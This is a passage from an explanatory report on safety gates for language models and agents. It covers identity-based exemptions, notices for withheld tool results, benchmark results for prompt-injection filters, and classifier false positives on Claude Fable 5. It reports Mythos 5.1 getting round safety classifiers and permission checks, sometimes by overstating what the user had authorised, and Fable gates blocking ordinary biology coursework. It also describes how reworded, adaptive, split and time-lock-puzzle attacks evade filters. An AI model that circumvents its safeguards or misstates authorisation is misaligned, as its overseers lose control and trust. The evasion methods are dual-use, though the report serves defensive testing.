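Anthropic also now tries to discourage probing by charging for refused requests in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, even when the model produced no output. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a thousand refused requests of 2,000 tokens each cost $16. That is unlikely to deter a well-funded attacker looking for a single jailbreak. It matters more for distillation, which may take millions of requests. Users whose harmless requests trigger these classifiers also have to pay.

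### Exemptions for verified users

A visible notice does little to help a security tester whose work repeatedly triggers the gate. Because the tester and a thief may send identical requests, Anthropic also considers who is asking when it decides what to allow.

Knowing who sent a request can help a gate decide whether to flag it. Suppose attackers are ten times as likely as legitimate users to send a particular request, and the gate flags anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If one in 1,000 requests from the general public is malicious, this request has about a 1% chance of being harmful when a member of the public sends it, and the gate should flag it. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified professionals is malicious, the chance is about 0.01% when one of them sends it, and the gate should let it through, even though the text and the classifier's evidence are the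 same. These figures are invented, and the benefit of using identity depends on how well the verification works.

Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, with looser biology safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that in August the cyber programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos due to follow. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

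The exemptions differ by subject and by model. The biology programme planned at Fable 5's launch would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity, which makes sense because a virologist has no special need to write malware. A verified security firm can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the cybersecurity programme doesn't include the newer Opus 5.5. Anthropic also uses what it calls "account trust signals" in its work on the Opus safeguards, so an account's standing may affect the results even for users who haven't applied for an exemption.

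Verification applies to an account, but the danger may come from someone other than its owner. Anyone who steals a verified user's login gets the exemption too. So does a stranger whose injected text reaches a verified user's agent, unless a separate gate checks for injections. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which could help it find such abuse later but wouldn't prevent the first instance.

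Another way to widen access is to limit the model's output. Claude Security, a product for business customers, uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws. The customer receives a list of findings and suggested repairs but can't chat with Mythos, so they can't directly ask it for an attack. If the customer wants help applying a repair, the software uses models they already have access to, and a person has to approve each change. This requires less trust in the user than full access does, but it is less useful to a tester who needs to show that a flaw is exploitable, because they get only a description and a suggested repair.

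### Notices and stopped steps in agents

An agent can often continue without one of its inputs, provided it knows that something is missing. Suppose an agent searches the web for reviews of a printer, and a gate flags the third of eight results. The software could replace that result with a notice like this invented one:

> Result 3 of 8 was withheld because it may contain a prompt injection. The other results are unaffected. Continue without this source and tell the user that it is missing.

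The notice identifies the result by number because an attacker may have written the page's title. The Cline incident described earlier began with an injection in a title, and a notice that repeated such a title would deliver the attack it was meant to stop. The notice also includes a request to tell the user, who might otherwise mistake a summary of seven reviews for a summary of eight. The software should put notices where text from web pages can't appear, or a stranger could forge one.

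An agent told that material has been withheld may look for a way around the restriction. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports cases in which Mythos 5.1, during internal use, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a related kind of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. The gate has to cover every route to the withheld material, because the agent might not follow an instruction to carry on without it.

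Even a correct flag can stop an agent from completing its task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without PromptGuard 2, a classifier that screens text for prompt injections. The agents ran on two open-weight models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and attempted two sets of office and household tasks. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the filter, then with it.

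| Model and test | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

The filter hardly affected how many tasks the agent finished when no attack was present, so false alarms on harmless text can't explain the tasks it lost under attack. With Gemma on AgentDojo, the agent finished about nine fewer tasks for every ten attacks the filter prevented. On AgentDyn, where hostile text can share a page with instructions the agent needs, the number of tasks lost was greater than the number of attacks prevented. Most likely, the filter withheld useful material along with the injection.

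The tasks could still be completed. Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma to behave as if the injections weren't there, and the trained model finished 80.5% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, while 1.0% of the attacks succeeded. They used fixed attacks, so the model might do worse against an attacker who adapted to it. But the experiment suggests that removing a whole tool result is often excessive when only one sentence in it is hostile.

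Asking a person can also stop a job. In one example, a user tells an agent to change a password without further help. The undefended model finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change. A model trained by an earlier method to resist injections stops when it needs the code and asks the user for it. If the user is away, the job waits until they return.

The same can happen with Fable through the API if the developer hasn't configured fallback. Suppose an agent is checking 200 invoices and the gate flags the sixtieth. The agent receives a refusal, and retrying will probably fail too, because the flagged invoice is still in its context. The job stops with 141 invoices unchecked. If the software instead replaces the flagged invoice with a notice and sets the original aside for an employee, the agent can check the other 199.

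## Harmful inputs that pass because they are reworded

Refusals, notices and fallback depend on the gate flagging the input. When a gate misses an injection, the model reads it like any other text. Rewording is a common cause of such misses. A gate may block one email that asks an assistant to forward the user's tax documents, then pass another that asks for the same thing in different words.

### What a gate learns from examples

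A classifier learns whatever separates its harmful training examples from its harmless ones. If every malicious email in the training set contains the word "override" and almost no harmless one does, the classifier can score nearly perfectly by looking for that word, and nothing in its training forces it to work out what the sender is trying to achieve.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let φ(x) be a surface feature of an input x, such as a word or its position, and let z be the label "harmless" or "attack". They expect shortcuts when

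$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

Taken literally, this condition can't hold if the labels are right, because intent then completely determines the label. It makes more sense if "intent" means the part of the intent that the classifier can easily pick up from the text.

To look for shortcuts, Li and colleagues used only harmless inputs and tried to change one surface feature at a time. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral, both trained to resist injections, and five separate classifiers.

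The first feature was position, since injections often come late in a prompt. To test it, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Mistral, trained with a method called SecAlign, failed to give a usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second ones. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, but that result is harder to interpret because its second question was in a separate input field. These training methods teach a model to treat text in such a field as data, so ignoring the question may have been the intended behavior.

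The second feature was vocabulary. The researchers took 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and ran the classifiers again.

| Classifier | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

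The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms but less than a fifth of LakeraGuard's, so something else about these prompts must have caused most of LakeraGuard's.

These are false alarms, and Li and colleagues did not measure missed attacks. But a gate that relies on certain words to recognise an attack is likely to have trouble with an attack that doesn't use them.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested more directly whether classifiers recognise unfamiliar attacks. He trained activation probes on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, as is usual, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored an AUC of 0.996, meaning it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving that dataset out of training, the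 AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe ranked 8.8% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%.

Part of the reason is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the dataset is enough to classify an example. A separate classifier could identify an example's dataset 96.6% of the time. In the probes that Fomin examined, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

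Paraphrases can change a verdict even when nobody is trying to get past the gate. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers and ran the results through six open guard models, which judge whether an answer is safe. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict to safe in 36% to 75% of cases where a guard was confident that the original answer was unsafe, compared with less than 1% of cases changing to unsafe where it was confident that the original was safe. The rates include round figures such as 50% and 75%, so there were probably few unsafe answers, and the exact rates are uncertain. The test covered answers rather than users' requests, and a gate on requests might do better or worse.

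Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer similar scores. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. But consistency is a poor goal by itself, because a guard that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent. Training the guards toward the average score of the paraphrases moved them closer to labeling everything safe and made them less accurate. A more cautious target avoided this.

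### Fixed and rewritten attacks on ten defences

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on rewording in agents. It tested ten defences on five main target models, first with a fixed, hand-written attack and then with attacks rewritten by a language model. The rewriting model was given only how often each version succeeded. It had no access to the agent, or to information about which defence was running or why an attempt had failed. An attacker who can post a hotel review and later count the payments reaching their account has about as much information.

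The main test used 57 tasks in banking, workplace chat and travel from AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues paired them with 21 attackers' goals, which gave 389 attack cases. The defences were of three kinds:

- Reminder and Spotlighting leave the text in place and tell the model not to follow instructions in it.
- PromptGuard, PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads the rest.
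- Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE limit what the agent can do.

These are the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of rewritten attacks | Clean utility | Utility under rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 42.4% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
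| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 34.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 49.6% |

The fixed attack succeeded 0.0% of the time against PIGuard, but more than a quarter of the rewritten attacks succeeded. In banking, the rewritten attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% against an agent with no defence. A company that chose PIGuard for a payments assistant because of the 0.0% result would have had very little protection against an attacker who adapted.

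The filters still helped somewhat. Without a defence, 52.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. PIGuard lowered that rate by a little under half, ProtectAI by about 70% and DataFilter by just over a third. These comparisons are rough because the rewriting model produced different attacks for each defence.

With some defences, and with no defence, the rewritten attacks were less successful than the fixed one. This is partly because Ma and colleagues required every reported attack to be new, even if the original worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher figure is the better guide to the risk.

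PIGuard and ProtectAI also remove a lot of harmless material. With no attack present, the agent finished 38 of the 57 tasks without a defence and 25 with PIGuard. With DataFilter, a language model that compares each tool result with the user's request, the agent finished only one task fewer than without a defence, but DataFilter let more of the rewritten attacks through. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent finished only 15 tasks. Among the defences that still worked against reworded attacks, Progent and ROPE had the smallest effect on the agent's ordinary work, probably because neither has to recognise an injection to stop it.

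A second test used 60 tasks from AgentDyn, which are more open-ended. On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the attack success rate from 6.6% to 14.8% with PIGuard, from 8.2% to 19.1% with ProtectAI and from 21.4% to 36.6% with DataFilter. With ProtectAI, the agent finished only one of the 60 tasks when no attack was present, yet nearly a fifth of the rewritten attacks still succeeded. The agent finished four tasks with Progent, 26 with ROPE and 28 with no defence.

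Ma and colleagues ran each test once and give no margins of error, so gaps of a few points mean little. For Progent and DRIFT, the rates probably understate the risk, because the rewriting model practised against a slightly different version of each defence than the final test used.

### Why a robust model makes any gate look good

Attack success depends on both the gate and the model behind it. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, rewording raised the attack success rate only from 0.0% to 4.6% with PIGuard, and from 4.6% to 6.4% with ProtectAI. PIGuard was the same classifier as before, but fewer of the rewritten attacks succeeded against Gemini even without a defence (34.7%), and the rewriting model may also have found less effective wordings.

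With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in one of 389 cases (0.3%). A gate that let everything through would have had the same result, so a supplier who tested a gate only on this model could advertise an attack success rate near zero without showing that the gate had stopped anything.

PIGuard reduced the number of successful rewritten attacks on Haiku from about seven to three, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 40 to 27. Preventing four attacks might justify losing 13 tasks if each attack could empty a bank account, but for most uses it wouldn't. With ProtectAI, the fixed attack succeeded in 2.8% of cases, more than without a defence, possibly because the filter deleted the sentences that would have led Haiku to resist the attack and left the rest in place.

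Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard again cut the fixed attack's success rate to 0.0%, but 8.2% of the rewritten attacks succeeded, and clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The study did not include the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### How much the user leaves open

How well a gate protects an agent also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three types by how much the request lets outside content determine what the agent does.

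- **Fully specified:** the user names the action and every detail, such as changing their address to one given in the request.
- **Details left open:** the user names the action, but the agent has to find some of the details elsewhere. For example, the user asks it to pay a bill, and the amount and the payee are in the file.
- **Action left open:** the user leaves the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page that the agent should work through.

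The table shows how often the rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

A filter might detect an order to send money when the user has asked only for a change of address, because the order is out of place. But a to-do list consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, so an item added by a stranger can pass as ordinary data. A stricter filter that removed everything that looked like an instruction wouldn't solve this, because it would delete the to-do list too.

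The same problem arises when the user's request leaves only a detail open. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that an attacker had tampered with. PIGuard removed almost all of the fixed attack, leaving the agent nothing to act on. It passed the rewritten bill unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. No sentence in that bill read like an instruction to an AI system. The gate could not have detected the fraud from the file alone, because nothing in the file showed which account the supplier really uses. A clerk would look up the supplier in the company's own records.

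The rates for the open-action type are uncertain because it contained only four tasks and 24 attack cases. ProtectAI's 45.8% is 11 successes out of 24, and even if all the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 65%. Some of the gap between the types may also reflect their subjects, because 13 of the 17 fully specified tasks were about travel, where attacks generally succeeded less often, and none of the open-action tasks were.

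AgentDyn provides a better check, with 12 open-action tasks and 114 attack cases. In its software and shopping tasks, attacks on fully specified requests succeeded at most 25.4% of the time under any defence, while attacks on open-action requests succeeded up to 77.8% of the time. The everyday-life tasks did not show this pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest the agent took similar steps in all of those tasks and so encountered the injections equally often.

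### Attackers with more resources

An attacker who knows the defence can do more damage. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used automated methods, human testers and large computing budgets to attack 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

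Four of the 12 were separate detectors like those in *AutoDojo*. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The automated attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider usually can't. The 71% success rate is therefore closer to a worst case, while the 28.0% in *AutoDojo* better represents an outsider with a small budget. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show how much the extra information helped the attacker.

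Keeping a filter's scores secret may not help much. When Ma and colleagues gave their rewriting model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model seems to have optimized for getting past the filter and produced text less likely to persuade the agent.

Training a model on known attacks did not protect it against new ones either. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, while Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Combining several detectors also failed to stop their attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks an ordinary mailbox receives.

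People found weaknesses that the automated methods missed. In an online contest, over 500 participants together succeeded in 100% of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for an automated attack. But a scenario counted as a success if even one participant succeeded, so the 100% is a poor estimate of how often a typical attacker would succeed.

None of these 12 defences was a gate like Anthropic's exchange classifiers, which withstood paid testers for far longer. Anthropic's weapons classifiers have a narrower task, because a request for a nerve agent is harmful whoever wrote it, while an instruction to pay a bill may be legitimate.

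### What theory rules out

Better training data might make a gate harder to fool, but mathematical results show that it can't make every gate reliable. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves two limits on filters that judge what a text means.

Some inputs contain computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set. A gate therefore can't correctly sort all such inputs by what their programs would do. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but the problem remains difficult in practice, as makers of antivirus software have found.

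The second limit concerns outputs. If a model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and the user may know how to undo it, any harmless-looking answer could be a harmful one in code. A filter that has to block every text from which the user could recover something harmful must then block everything or nothing. That standard is much stricter than any real service uses. The proof covers only outputs, so it doesn't show that a filter on inputs must fail in the same way.

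Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, deal with gates on inputs. They prove that, for some models, no gate that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. One kind uses the function

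$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r and then keep squaring the result, t times in all. Someone who does know them can first replace the huge exponent with

$$e = 2^t \bmod \phi(n)$$

where φ(n), which is easy to calculate from the primes, counts the whole numbers up to n that share no factor with it. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the puzzle's maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else is thought to need a billion.

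In the proof, the harmful request is locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the gate does not. The gate therefore can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary harmless one, while the model solves the puzzle and acts on the request.

So nobody can guarantee that a fast input filter that uses little compute will protect every possible model. Developers have a strong reason to use such filters, since the small classifiers described earlier run on all traffic because they need so little compute. Other theorems cover models that share a secret key with the attacker, filters on outputs, and some filters that edit a prompt instead of blocking it.

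The theorem is about a model that Ball and colleagues constructed for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. It doesn't show that any model in use today behaves this way. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles and take a billion steps to solve them. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a gate will miss real attacks, which could be 40% of the time or almost never.

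It also does not cover a gate as powerful as the model, or one that can read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues reply that if a gate is as capable as the model and can be trusted, people might as well use the gate instead of the model. That argument makes sense when the model is untrustworthy. It is weaker for prompt injection, where the operator trusts the model but not the email. The operator can run a second copy of the model, without tools, as the gate, though this takes more computing.

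A gate that searches for exact strings avoids much of the problem of rewording because it doesn't have to judge meaning. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a check that searched the model's answers for known secret values allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The check protects only the values on its list. A company can list all its own passwords, though it could never list every phrasing of a harmful input.

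### Requests split into harmless parts

Some harmful requests pass undisguised because the user splits them into parts. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a harmful program may consist of functions with ordinary uses. A user could ask for each function in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. A gate that checks one message at a time may classify each one correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

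Splitting a harmful request into innocuous parts works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and for some dangerous projects that is the knowledge they lack. Splitting is therefore probably a bigger worry with a moderately skilled programmer than with a novice who wants a weapon.

A monitor has to look at the whole sequence to catch a split request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes sequences in which every other request is harmless and unrelated to the attacker's aim. A monitor gets credit only if it flags the sequence within a certain window, which closes when the agent carries out the harm. Flags raised before the window opens don't count, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every conversation at the start.

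Monitoring whole sequences of requests means storing more of what people write, and a monitor can only connect requests that it can trace to the same user. By the time the pattern is clear, the model has already answered the earlier requests, so at best the gate can block the later ones.

### How to test for rewording

A test for rewording should begin with attacks that the gate was not trained on in any form. If a team has ten versions of one attack, it should put all ten in either the training set or the test set. If it splits them, the gate may recognise the test versions because they resemble the ones it was trained on. Fomin's results suggest going further and keeping everything from one source, such as all the attacks written by a particular group of testers, out of the training set.

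The team should then count how many attacks get through in at least one version, as well as how many individual texts do. Suppose a gate catches 95% of reworded attacks and an attacker tries ten versions of the same one. If the results were independent, at least one version would get through about 40% of the time, since

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

In practice, a gate that catches one version is more likely to catch the others, so the true figure is probably lower, but the team has to measure it.

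The test should also include harmless texts, especially ones that resemble attacks, such as a security newsletter that quotes an old injection. If the gate blocks the newsletter but passes a reworded attack, it is probably relying on vocabulary.

The next step is adaptive testing, in which the attackers see whether they succeeded and try again. A short test can reveal a lot. In *AutoDojo*, the attack success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting and only 30.8% after twelve. The team should also test the original attacks and count whichever version does better. Nasr and colleagues recommend including human testers who know how the defence works. Every change to the gate needs a new adaptive test, because attackers will adapt to the new version too.

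Each test also needs a run without the gate. Otherwise, the team may credit the gate with stopping attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. Keeping separate counts of the attacks the gate flagged and the attacks that succeeded also helps. If the model resists nearly every attack, the team can repeat the test with a weaker model behind the same gate to see what the gate contributes.

Finally, the team should report the results by task type and weight them by what its users actually ask for. ProtectAI's overall rate of 15.4% comes from a test in which only 6% of the attack cases involved an open action. Suppose half of a company's requests leave the action open, 30% leave details open and 20% are fully specified. With the same rates for each type, the expected attack success rate would be

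$$0.5 \times 45.8\% + 0.3 \times 18.5\% + 0.2 \times 3.9\% \approx 29\%$$

That is nearly twice the published average, with the same gate and the same model.

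## What is lost when a harmless input is withheld

An operator who learns that reworded attacks get past a gate will probably make it stricter, and a stricter gate withholds more harmless material, such as a student's question about evolution. A filter that removes a web page because of one hostile advertisement also removes the prices the agent was looking for. A gate may also stop a legitimate job because it receives only a fragment, without the purpose, authorisation or history that would show the job is legitimate. These losses all belong in C, the loss from withholding a harmless input, but they have different remedies, so an operator should count them separately.

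### Exam questions that Fable 5 blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports how often Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked ordinary questions in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released the model. An anonymous tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and put each one to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Claude Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

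| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which of taste, hearing and smell are chemical senses. Claude Code stopped with an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, instead of passing the question to a weaker model. A student would lose one answer, but an agent that had handed the question to a helper agent could lose the whole job.

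The test has limits. One unknown person ran it at one point in time, and Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time without changing the model. The questions weren't a random sample. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, because half of them came from biology, chemistry and medicine, and a test with more philosophy would have produced a lower figure.

Fifteen questions per subject is also very few. If the true rates for biology and virology were equal, a gap this large would occur about 10% of the time, so the results are weak evidence for the tester's conclusion that the gate couldn't distinguish coursework from research. The zero for computer security is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

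Other evidence on security is mixed. In June, Endor Labs, a software security company, gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and recorded no blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI had nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions refused. The gate probably reacted to what the user wanted done more than to the subject, so a team can't predict its losses from its field alone.

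### Test scores with and without fallback

Companies that rank AI models ran into the same blocks. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, with Opus 4.8 set up to answer whatever Fable's gate flagged. Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of those tasks were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% on a set of office tasks.

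The Batch reports a much higher figure for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, where Fable refused about 35% of tasks. Opus took over those tasks partway through, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 22.0% with the diverted tasks included. That difference may not be the full loss, because the evaluators had no access to Fable without its gate and couldn't measure what it would have scored on the diverted tasks.

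Vals AI scored its tests twice, once including the fallback model's answers and once counting every fallback as a failure. The figures below come from The Batch for Fable 5 and from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (a mix of work tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
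| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (keeping computer systems running) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers, ranking second, and 55.56% without them, ranking 94th. Users of Anthropic's apps get something close to the higher score, while developers who haven't configured fallback get something close to the lower one. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that the gate blocked and Opus then answered correctly. For exam questions like these, C is therefore close to zero with fallback and close to the full value of the answer without it.

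Fallback seems to have recovered less on SRE Bench, where it was involved in 195 of 262 tasks. The two scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback succeeded (16%). Some of that difference may be because the blocked tasks were harder. But a weaker model is more likely to match a stronger one on a multiple-choice question than on a long repair job it takes over partway through.

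Retraining a gate can also move the losses to new users. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by Mercor, a company that builds tests from professional work, estimates how much the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report affected ordinary coding work. Fable's score on the same software engineering test fell by about 10 points to 54.8% after the change. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from the records that running software produces, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. On a separate test, Fable completed 243 of 480 professional-services tasks, down from 246. The estimate is rough because Mercor inferred the cause from the timing and the kind of task and did not report how many fallbacks occurred.

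### Why the average looked low

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions is compatible with a gate that blocks nearly every biology question, because few sessions involve biology. The overall rate is

$$F = \sum_g w_g f_g$$

where w_g is the share of sessions that come from group g and f_g is the share of that group's sessions with a fallback. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology and the gate triggers in 90% of those, but in only 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.03 × 90% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 3.7%. Anthropic could truthfully report a figure under 5% while biologists met the gate in nine sessions out of ten. (These shares are invented.)

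Tests give higher figures partly because they contain far more science than ordinary traffic does. The figures also measure different things. Anthropic counted sessions, while Artificial Analysis counted tasks in June. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its tests of Fable 5.1. Going from 8% of tasks to 4% of tokens isn't necessarily an improvement, since a blocked exam question may need only a short answer.

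### Anthropic's reply and the August update

In its August post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic said that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company had therefore chosen to accept the loss of high-school biology, using a much wider version of the safety margin described earlier. Its reason was that Fable could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

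This defence is reasonable if the comparison is with a delayed launch. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the day before, and programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner. It is less convincing for people whose work stopped with an error message, or who paid for a model and couldn't use it in their own field.

The update that Anthropic announced on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement in everyday health and educational questions, such as what a blood test result means, and in clinical questions from healthcare workers.

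The 85% measures only the drop in flags. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, of which 20 were dangerous, and the new one flags 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 12. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new classifier is more accurate or reduced false alarms partly by missing more dangerous requests.

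An average reduction can also leave a specialist with almost nothing. In September, after the update, LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times. The model refused every long task and answered only seven of the 100 drug-development tasks in one set. It almost always refused work on pathogens, and it refused some tasks with less obvious risks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. But it never refused work on laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish. LatchBio chose the tasks and sells to the researchers affected, so its results may not represent all biology. They are consistent, though, with Anthropic's warning that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

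The losses have shrunk since June but haven't disappeared. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. On its product page for the current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic still warns that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models.

### Useful text removed with a suspect passage

An agent can lose information it needs even when the user's request gets through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this loss with 60 tasks in shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and daily life, which take 7.1 steps on average. Each task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Older tests rarely include such instructions. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change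 its plan after it sees outside content, so a filter can do well there by treating every outside instruction as an attack.

Li, Wen and colleagues paired the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 attack cases. These are the results for three filters protecting a GPT-4o agent.

| Filter | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
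| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

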